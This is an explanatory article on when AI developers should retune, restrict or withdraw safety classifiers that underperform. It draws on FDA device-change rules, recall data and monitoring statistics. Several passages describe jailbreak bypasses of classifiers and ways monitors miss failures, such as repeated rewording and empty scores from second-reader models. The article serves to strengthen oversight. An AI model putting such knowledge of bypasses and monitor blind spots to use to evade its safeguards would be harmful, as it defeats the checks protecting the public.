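# When AI developers should retire safety classifiers that underperform after release

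## What a safety classifier does and what it means to retire one

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels requests to an AI model, or the model's outputs, as harmful or acceptable, so the developer can block, reroute or review the harmful ones. Most safety classifiers are AI models, smaller and cheaper to run than the model they guard. They are one kind of safeguard (any measure that limits harm from a model), and the leading developers do not rely on them alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which came out shortly before the company's model GPT-6 Astra, describes three layers: training the model to refuse, running classifiers around it, and later detecting and disrupting misuse.

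The developer has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes rules in ordinary language, generates artificial examples from them and trains its classifiers on those examples. One such rule, which appears in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, allows the model to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the treaty banning chemical weapons. A developer can therefore change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules, without making it better at telling cases apart.

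### Where the classifier sits

A developer can run a classifier on the request, on the output, or later on the record of use. A classifier that reads only one side of a conversation can miss harm, because an output may look innocent without the request that produced it. Anthropic at first ran separate classifiers on inputs and outputs, then replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each output together with its request. In tests by human attackers, successful bypasses (prompting methods that get past a safeguard, often called jailbreaks) fell by more than half, but the computation required rose by 50%.

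To reduce computation, Anthropic split the work into two stages. The first classifier uses very little computation and screens all traffic by reading the numerical patterns inside the model as it produces text. Only the exchanges it flags go to a stronger, slower classifier, which makes the final decision. The first stage can flag too much because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

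OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a second model works out which risk category, if any, a response falls into. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

Later review examines accounts rather than single messages, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, and only the pattern reveals the harm. For companies that build products on GPT-5, repeated high-risk requests lead to an error and a warning email, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the company loses access to the model. This review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, so it complements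 real-time filters but cannot replace them.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or share of requests that are harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

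| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses only five harmful requests, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 95 divided by 5,095, or just under 2%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most of what even a good classifier flags is harmless.

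Positive predictive value alone is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's quality. If harmful requests rose from 100 to 1,000 per million, the same classifier's positive predictive value would rise roughly eightfold, to about 16%, even though only the amount of misuse had changed.

Suppose that, in this example, a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% and the false positive rate to 2%. The classifier would catch three more harmful requests per million and wrongly flag about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those three requests could lead to. The change would make no sense for a spam filter but may well be reasonable for a filter against biological weapons.

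OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows a similar trade-off. In a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they measure the safeguards as a whole and not the classifiers alone.

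Some developers accept such errors on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 to trigger on many requests it knew were probably benign. The company calls these requests a safety margin. An attacker gains little of value from a bypass that works only on requests within the margin.

The margin makes error rates harder to compare. In the same announcement, benign requests that fall in the margin count as false positives. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which appears to exclude the margin. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic also stated that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared with a false positive rate per request, because a session can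 hold many requests and the figure includes correct flags.

### Four kinds of tool

How far a developer can act on a failing classifier depends on how much control it kept when it released the tool.

| Kind of tool | What the developer can still do | What is out of its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the developer's own service | Change, replace or remove it for every user at once | Very little |
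| Hosted filter that others call | Change it or close it centrally | The thresholds customers choose and what they do with a flag |
| Downloadable filter | Publish a better version and advise users to switch | Every copy already on someone else's machine |
| Public detection tool | Change it or close it | The judgments people have already made with it |

The classifiers around Fable 5 are filters inside the developer's own service. Other filters are hosted for outside customers, such as Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. Customers build these scores into their own moderation systems, so closing the service breaks part of each customer's system. Other filters can be downloaded, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Their developers do not see the traffic that passes through the copies, so they may learn that a copy is failing later than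 anyone else.

*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced the best-known public detection tool, which judged whether an AI had written a passage that a user pasted in. The tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A teacher who checked 100 essays, ten of them written by AI, could expect about eleven flags, about eight of them against honest students. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, less than six months after its release, citing its low accuracy. The withdrawal prevented new errors but did not help anyone whom a teacher had already accused.

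### Ways of underperforming

Some classifiers were never as good as claimed. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, a version of Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. The filter's training data may have included the public prompts or close variants of them, or the new prompts may have been harder. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a company that chose the filter for its public score would have got much worse performance than it expected. Young also found that the LlamaGuard filters correctly passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

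Other classifiers get worse over time. The usual cause is drift, a change in the inputs or the guarded model that alters the classifier's performance after release, even though the classifier itself stays the same. For example, a filter built for chat may end up checking the work of AI agents, which carry out long series of actions. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores of 9.83 and 4.26 on two benchmarks of this kind. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100. Upgrading the guarded model can similarly worsen classifiers that read a model's internal patterns, because those patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes such classifiers separately for each model.

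A bypass can suddenly reduce a classifier's sensitivity to near zero for one person's requests, even while its sensitivity on ordinary traffic stays at 95%. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found, often within hours, bypasses that worked across many prohibited cybersecurity requests. Its testers had inside information that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to block the specific bypasses, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both regard some bypasses as close to inevitable, so finding one cannot by itself justify retiring a classifier.

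A classifier can also underperform by blocking too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead, which is called fallback. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defends this choice on the grounds that it allowed the company to release the model weeks or months earlier. Overblocking can also make a classifier impractical. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a refusal rate of 0.38% and 23% extra computing limited the use of Anthropic's earlier system in live service. Its successor wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or about 500 per million instead of 3,800.

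### The possible responses

The mildest response is to retune the classifier by moving its threshold or changing which uses it is meant to block. Retuning is quick, but it can improve the reported error rate without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model. The single figure does not show how much of the drop came from this policy change and how much from better classification.

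A developer can also replace the classifier with a newly trained one. For the biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules over several weeks, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained. Fallbacks on biology dropped by about 85% in its tests. Replacement can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When researchers at Amazon found a bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

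Restriction keeps the tool or the model in service but narrows its use. The maker of a hosted filter might limit it to the languages it has tested well in. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk and reserves some capabilities for vetted users.

Suspending a tool or model means taking it out of service temporarily, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 itself in June 2026. Retirement is permanent. A developer may choose either form of withdrawal, or an authority may order it.

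### Withdrawing a filter and withdrawing the model it guards

Withdrawing a filter that guards a model can make matters worse. In the earlier example of a million requests, if drift cut the filter's sensitivity from 95% to 50%, it would let through 50 harmful requests instead of five. That is a serious failure, but removing the filter and changing nothing else would let all 100 through to whatever other safeguards remain.

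Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and, on the same day, released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Removing Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would in effect give everyone the restricted model. A developer in that position can retire the classifiers only if it has a replacement ready or also restricts or withdraws the model.

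Removing a filter is less risky when little depends on it. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.6 runs without blocking cybersecurity filters, and OpenAI's text detector could be removed without exposing a model because it wasn't protecting one. There is also an argument for removing a protective filter that has become very weak, since other teams may have relaxed their own checks because they trust it. That possibility is also a reason to tell those teams first and to have another safeguard in place before removing the filter.

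### Why medical testing is a useful comparison

A diagnostic test does much the same job as a safety classifier. It sorts cases into positive and negative, often by a cut-off, and it can make the same two errors, missing some people who have the disease and flagging some who do not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates test kits as medical devices, uses the same definition of sensitivity in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The agency recommends evaluating a test on the people for whom its maker intends it, and warns that the estimates would probably differ with other subjects, or with the same subjects at another time. This problem is worse for safety classifiers because people deliberately look for ways to evade them. In both fields, the figures from before release are provisional, and the product has to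 be evaluated again once people are using it.

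## Setting the performance claim and the withdrawal criteria before release

Before releasing a classifier, a developer can more easily decide how badly it would have to perform to be taken out of service. The written answer is a withdrawal criterion, a condition that triggers withdrawal. A developer that waits until the classifier is failing has to set this threshold while customers rely on the tool and bring in revenue. Every bad result then has a possible excuse, since perhaps the test was unusually hard or the next version is nearly ready. Some of these excuses will be true, which makes the false ones harder to reject.

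OpenAI's text detector, which caught only 26% of AI-written text, shows why developers should set performance criteria before release. If OpenAI had required a sensitivity of at least 50%, for example, it would not have released the tool, and teachers could not have used it against students.

A developer knows least about a classifier before release, so the criteria it sets then may be wrong. The developer should be free to revise them, but a revision should apply only to later tests, never to a result the developer has already seen.

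### The written claim

A criterion needs a claim to measure against. The table gives one for an invented filter that guards a developer's own chat model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Screening requests to the chat model; not the work of AI agents |
| Languages and topics | English and Spanish; requests for help writing or spreading malicious software |
| Threshold | Flag at a score of 0.70 or above |
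| Minimum sensitivity | 90% in each language (95% measured at release) |
| Maximum false positive rate | 1% in each language (0.5% measured at release) |
| Test data | For each language, 2,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless requests, none used in training |
| Comparison | The first released version, the version now in service, and the model with no filter |

The performance claim applies only to the filter's intended use. A developer that wants to extend the filter to agents' work needs a new test and a new claim.

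Reporting separate figures for each language keeps a strong result in one from hiding a weak result in another. For example, if 90% of the harmful test items were in English and 10% were in Spanish, a filter that caught 96% of the English items and only half of the Spanish items would still score 91.4% overall.

Both error rates hold only at the stated threshold. If customers of a hosted filter choose their own thresholds, its developer should publish error rates for several thresholds. The developer also has to define a false positive. It should state whether harmless requests inside a deliberate safety margin count, and whether the rate is per request or per session.

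The claimed minimum is lower than the measured figure because any test result depends partly on chance. If a filter catches 38 of 40 harmful items, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99%. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval narrows to about 91% to 97%. Only the larger test supports a claim of at least 90% sensitivity, so the claim should include the number of items tested.

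The source of the test items matters as much as their number. Young's test of downloadable filters showed that a high score on public prompts may be poor evidence of performance on new ones. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices, recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The agency also asks makers who reuse a test set to explain how they will avoid learning its contents. A classifier developer can hold back part of its test set and write new items for every round of testing.

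The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version before it. Comparing it only with the version before it lets small losses add up. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates can all pass and still lower a filter's sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Comparison with the unfiltered model shows how much protection the filter adds, which is less than its sensitivity suggests if the model already refuses most of the requests that the filter catches.

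### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A medical device maker normally needs new authorization before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new submission for every significant update. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and its website dates the current version August 2025.

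In a plan, the maker first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific, testable changes. A device maker may plan to improve measured performance by retraining on new data of the same kind, to accept input from additional equipment, or to tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. A plan cannot cover changes to the intended use, or most changes to the conditions and patients the device is for.

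One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a safety classifier. Intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant drop in false alarms and requires sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained version passes, the maker may release it without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs new authorization.

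If a new version of a device fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable, but a classifier developer without a regulator could use it to retest until it got a pass. The developer should record every run and document the cause of a failure before any retest that its plan did not provide for. If a device maker departs from its authorized plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA may seek to seize it.

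The maker of Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original (specificity is the share of healthy cases a test correctly clears). It also had to perform at least as well as the previous version in subgroups of patients. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans.

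Regulators elsewhere are moving toward a similar approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), calls for quantitative and statistically sound acceptance criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, a change does not require a new assessment if the provider defined it at the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

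These plans mainly cover changes the maker chooses to make, but drift can worsen a product that nobody has changed. The FDA expects makers to monitor devices after an update and asks whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but it does not set a performance level at which a device must be withdrawn. Its separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A developer that uses such a plan for a classifier therefore has to add its own withdrawal criteria.

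### Adapting the plan to a classifier

For the invented filter, the division might look like this.

| Planned change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new examples of the same harms | Fewer false positives, with sensitivity no more than one point below the first release |
| Move the threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 | Both error rates within the claim at the new setting |
| Support a new version of the guarded model | Full test in both languages, with the new model running |

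Adding French, screening the work of agents or changing which requests count as harmful would fall outside the plan and require a new claim. Changes to the rules on harmful requests are easy to overlook because a developer can change the rules and retrain the classifier in the same week. Part of the fall in false positives that Anthropic reported for its cybersecurity safeguards came from such a change. Under such a plan, the developer would first test the new classifier against the old rules and report that result separately.

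A developer also needs a faster process for emergencies, because it may have to respond to a bypass within hours. It could allow an emergency version to exceed the maximum false positive rate for up to 14 days, as long as sensitivity on the ordinary test set does not fall. Without the time limit, the emergency version could become permanent.

No regulator like the FDA reviews a classifier developer's plan, so someone outside the team that built the classifier should approve the plan and any later change to it. The FDA likewise expects to review most changes to an authorized plan as part of a new submission.

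### What device recalls show about timing

A plan also needs review dates. Medical device recalls offer some evidence of when problems are discovered, although a recall under US law can mean correcting a product that stays in use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 60 devices with 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall and a device as one event. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) fell within a year of authorization, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through 510(k), the FDA's usual route to market.

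The share of recall events counts some devices many times, so the same study's estimates of the time to a device's first recall are more useful here. About 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, so roughly two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorization to the end of August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. A quarter of these recalls came within 263 days and another quarter after 1,092 days. The median is probably somewhat too short, because a device authorized in 2023 could count toward it only if its maker recalled it quickly.

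Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues counted 43, partly because they used different lists of devices. Ren and colleagues took their list of devices and recalls from the earlier dataset in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which also counted 43 recalls among 903 devices. Lee and colleagues searched later and included 47 more devices. Those devices seem unlikely to account for all 17 extra recalls, so the two groups may also have matched devices to recalls differently. Neither paper reconciles the figures.

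The studies also differ on whether testing before release predicts fewer recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the later study, by Ren and colleagues, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study, 7.2% of those whose records did not show whether there was one, and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information had a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time (hazard ratio 1.39), but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as increased because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Together, the two papers make it plausible that untested devices fail more often, but the second adds only weak support.

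### When the first reviews should fall

A first review after a year would be too late for a product that changes as rarely as a medical device. Reviews at three and six months would have come before at least three-quarters of the recalls in the later study. Even that schedule may be slow, since the recall date is when the maker acted, and the fault must have begun earlier. Annual reviews should continue past the third year because a quarter of the recalls came around then or later.

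The day counts apply poorly to software that its developer updates every week. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, explains that makers generally lock AI devices after authorization. A device is therefore often about as old as its current version, whereas a filter updated weekly would be on about its 65th version after 458 days. Hardware also distorts the comparison, because makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a device but only 2.1% of the standalone software.

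Recall records probably also miss much of the slow decline that concerns a classifier developer. *AEGIS* notes that makers do not have to report gradual loss of performance to the FDA, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the maker had not labelled as recalls.

The early clustering of problems is more likely to carry over, since release is also when a classifier is first exposed to real users. The review schedule should restart whenever the developer makes a change large enough to need an entry in its plan. A sensible schedule would include reviews one day and one week after each such change, and a monthly check even if the developer has changed nothing, because users and attackers change too. A service with little traffic may need longer to collect enough harmful requests to measure the classifier's performance.

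The performance claim can also have an expiry date. Lee and colleagues propose authorizations that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, and one of them, Tinglong Dai, suggested a five-year limit to MedTech Dive. For a classifier, six months would be more realistic. An expiry date puts the burden on the developer to show that the classifier still works, so nobody else has to prove that it has failed.

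### A worked set of criteria

Suppose the developer tests the hypothetical filter each month on 500 new harmful requests in each language. The following levels apply to each language separately.

| Level | Condition | Action | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensitivity below 92% in one check | Repeat the check on new items and find the cause | Lead engineer for the filter | Repeat within 3 days; written cause within 10 |
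| Restriction | Below 90% in both the check and the repeat | Allow only vetted accounts to use the main model for computer security; send other such requests to a less capable model | Head of safeguards | 48 hours after the repeat |
| Withdrawal | Below 80% in one check, or 30 days of restriction without a repaired version that passes | Return to an earlier version that passes today's test; if none does, suspend the model's help with computer security | Chief risk officer, who does not report to the product team | 24 hours |

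The developer sets the levels according to how much harm it will tolerate. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, the filter misses 5 of them at its release sensitivity of 95%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 80%. This developer has decided that twice the original number of misses calls for restriction and that four times is unacceptable. The levels should be much tighter for a filter against biological weapons.

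The repeat check guards against low scores caused by chance. A filter with a true sensitivity of 92% would score below 90% on 500 items about one time in 20, but would do so twice in a row only about one time in 400. A score below 80% needs no repeat, because a filter that meets its minimum would almost never score that low by chance. The 24 hours allow time to rule out a broken test.

Suppose that in March the filter catches 462 of the 500 Spanish requests, or 92.4%, and no one has to act. In April it catches 446, or 89.2%. The lead engineer repeats the check two days later, and the filter catches 441, or 88.2%. The head of safeguards now has 48 hours to restrict Spanish requests, while English requests, where the filter still catches 95%, remain unrestricted. To keep the restriction from lasting indefinitely, the chief risk officer has to withdraw the filter for Spanish if no repaired version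 has passed after 30 days, even though its sensitivity stayed well above 80%.

False positives need their own levels, such as a warning at 0.8%, restriction at 1% and withdrawal at 3%. Restriction here means fallback instead of refusal. The monthly check could miss a new bypass, so the developer can add a separate condition. If a confirmed bypass works across most of the topic and is still open after seven days, the head of safeguards restricts the model as if sensitivity had fallen below 90%.

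The developer should record who holds each post and who their deputy is. If a deadline passes without a decision, the action takes effect automatically. The decision-maker may postpone it once, for up to seven days, by giving written reasons to someone outside the product team.

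## Detecting that a classifier has got worse

A withdrawal criterion is useful only if the developer can tell when the classifier has met it. False positives are fairly easy to notice, because a student whose chemistry homework is blocked sees the refusal and may complain. Missed harmful requests are harder to notice, since someone who gets a request for help with a weapon past the filter has no reason to report it.

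The developer can also count false positives directly, because they are all among the flagged items. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter flags about 5,095, and staff could check a random 500 of those in a few days. Misses are harder to find because they are among the 994,905 requests that passed.

The number of flags hardly changes when a filter starts to miss more harmful requests. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, the filter would flag 45 fewer requests per million, but the total commonly varies by about 70 by chance. The share of flags that are truly harmful would fall from 1.9% to 1.0%. Reviewers who checked every flag could notice that, but the share would fall by much the same amount if the filter had not changed and the number of harmful requests had halved.

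A developer that relies on complaints to judge its classifier will tend to loosen it, because raising the threshold reduces complaints while the additional harmful content it misses goes unnoticed.

### What an empty review can prove

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen requests that the classifier passed and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate of misses among passed requests at about 3/*n*. For 10,000 requests, the limit is about 0.03%. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the rate *p* at which a review would find no misses only one time in 20.

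In a million requests, a rate of up to 0.03% means the filter could have missed up to 300 harmful ones. If it caught 95 harmful requests in the same period, its sensitivity could be as low as 95 / (95 + 300), or 24%. A review that found no misses is also consistent with five misses in the million requests and a sensitivity of 95%, so it cannot distinguish a good filter from one that misses about three-quarters of harmful requests.

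The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many harmful cases the developer has, regardless of how many harmless ones it reviews. To measure a sensitivity near *s* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*² harmful cases. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 456 cases. A margin of one point would take about 1,825.

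At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 4.6 million random requests to find 456 harmful ones. At a minute each, that is roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. A developer that claims a minimum sensitivity in each language needs 456 cases for each. Random review is still worth doing on a small scale because it can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for, but it can't provide the sensitivity estimate needed for a withdrawal criterion.

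### Other ways to find misses

The easiest way for a developer to get harmful cases is to send known harmful requests to the live system and count how many get through. These tests also check the rest of the system, including whether the filter is still switched on and whether someone has changed its threshold.

Planted cases measure a classifier's sensitivity to the harm its developer has thought of. They usually overestimate its sensitivity to real attacks, because attackers look for whatever the test set leaves out. Young's test of downloadable filters showed how large this gap can be. A deliberately difficult test set can instead underestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

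A developer needs to test a filter on both a fixed set of cases and new ones. An unchanged filter should give the same answers to the fixed set each time, so different answers show that something in the system has changed. Customers of a hosted filter can also use a fixed set to catch unannounced changes by their supplier, such as those made to Perspective API. New cases show whether an unchanged filter is getting worse at catching attacks as attackers change their methods.

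Reviewers can also concentrate on passed requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. They then have to weight each miss by how heavily they sampled the group it came from. If they read one request in two from that group, each miss counts as two, and if they read one in 200, each counts as 200.

Suppose 10,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold and the other 985,000 scored lower. Reviewers read 5,000 from each group. They find two misses in the first group, which suggests four in total there, and none in the second. By the rule of three, the second group could still contain up to about 590. The method is good at finding misses near the threshold but provides very little information about requests that the filter confidently judged harmless, and a successful bypass can score that low. A developer that reported only the four misses would leave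 out the possible misses in the second group.

A stronger, slower model can check everything the filter lets through. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it will send about 1,000 per million to human reviewers, which is manageable. Overlap between the two models also gives an estimate of the filter's sensitivity. If the stronger model checks all the traffic and finds 80 harmful requests, 76 of which the filter caught, the filter's sensitivity appears to be 95%.

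That estimate assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If a bypass let another 100 harmful requests past both models, the estimate would still be 95%, but the filter would have caught only 95 of 200, or 47.5%. Two models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same requests, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

The second reader can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. With output limited to 16 tokens (word fragments), three such models from OpenAI and Google used up the limit on hidden text and returned no valid score for any of 100 requests. Software that fills in a default score for an empty reply would hide this failure. The developer should count empty replies as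 failures and also test the second reader with planted cases.

Reports from users and from people harmed by an output can reveal failures that no test set covers. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the model, and a news story can prompt hundreds of reports about a single failure. They also don't show the total number of harmful requests, so the developer cannot calculate a failure rate from them. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review, found underreporting, missing denominators and late signals in some of the evidence on medical devices. It notes that such evidence is mainly useful for spotting trends and suggesting hypotheses.

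Outside testers try to break the filter. A success proves that a bypass exists but does not show how many people are using it. Testers may also have more skill, time or information than most attackers, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers had before the release of GPT-5.6. If they find nothing, the filter may be strong, or they may have had too little time. They help measurement most by supplying new material for the planted test set.

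A further problem with every method that uses live traffic is that the classifier influences the evidence used to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in medicine. A doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the illness, which makes the correct warning look like a false alarm. With a safety classifier, a refused user may reword the request and try again. Someone who is refused ten times and succeeds on the eleventh attempt adds ten catches and one miss, a sensitivity of 91% per request, even though that person got what they wanted. Developers should therefore also count by person or account.

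### Keeping a running total

A developer that tests monthly can miss a sudden decline for weeks. If it instead spreads its planted cases over the month, it can use a cumulative sum chart, a factory quality-control method that updates a running total after every case.

The developer first chooses an acceptable miss rate, here 5%, and a rate it wants to detect quickly, here 10%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each miss adds the natural logarithm of 0.10 / 0.05, or 0.693, to a running total. A catch is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each catch adds the logarithm of 0.90 / 0.95, or −0.054. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4. The results since the total was last zero are then about 55 times as likely under a 10% miss rate as under a 5% one.

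| Test cases | Result | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | All caught | −0.054 each | 0 |
| 21 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 22 to 29 | All caught | −0.432 | 0.261 |
| 30 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.954 |
| 31 to 35 | All caught | −0.270 | 0.684 |
| 36 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.377 |
| 37 to 70 | All caught | −1.836 | 0 |

About 13 catches cancel one miss. At a 5% miss rate there are 19 catches for every miss on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 10% there are only nine, and the total rises by about 0.207 for every ten cases. Dividing the alarm threshold of 4 by that rate predicts an alarm after roughly 200 test cases. The true average is nearer 160, because the floor at zero limits how far lucky runs of catches can lower the total. The floor also stops a year of good results from building up a large negative total that would delay the alarm if the filter later got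 worse.

The hypothetical filter in the earlier example has 500 new cases a month in each language, or about 17 a day. If its miss rate doubled overnight, the chart would usually trigger an alarm within about two weeks.

Even if the miss rate stays at 5%, the total will reach 4 by chance about once in every 3,000 to 4,000 cases, or every six to eight months at 500 cases a month. Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 5 would cut false alarms by nearly two-thirds but delay detection of a real doubling of the miss rate by about 50 cases.

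The more charts a developer keeps, the more false alarms it will get. With 20 charts, for different languages and topics, it could expect about three a month. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, which discusses extra models that check a radiology tool, warns that false alarms can add to clinicians' mental load and reduce their trust in the system. Engineers who have investigated several false alarms may likewise take the next alarm less seriously. The first response to an alarm should therefore take little time and effort, like the repeat check in the earlier criteria.

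The chart is also reliable only if the test cases stay about equally difficult. If their writers start producing harder ones in May, the total will rise even though the filter has not changed. To check for this, the developer can mix April's and May's cases, remove the dates, and ask reviewers to rate how difficult each case is.

### Watching the scores alone

Two studies from 2026 show that monitoring a classifier's own outputs, such as its scores or confidence, can be misleading. Developers may be tempted to rely on these outputs because they are free, while labelled cases cost money.

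In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that read a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode a text inside the model. These representations can change when the developer updates the model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic comments, using two Qwen models' representations of 10,000 comments. They then simulated an update by adding random noise to the representations of the test comments.

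They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has a ROC-AUC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has 50%. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold does not affect it.

Adding noise of size 0.02 lowered the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. An engineer monitoring average confidence would have seen a drop of only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors came with high confidence. The classifier calculates its confidence from a comment's distance to the line between toxic and acceptable. The noise pushed many comments across that line but left them about as far from it as before.

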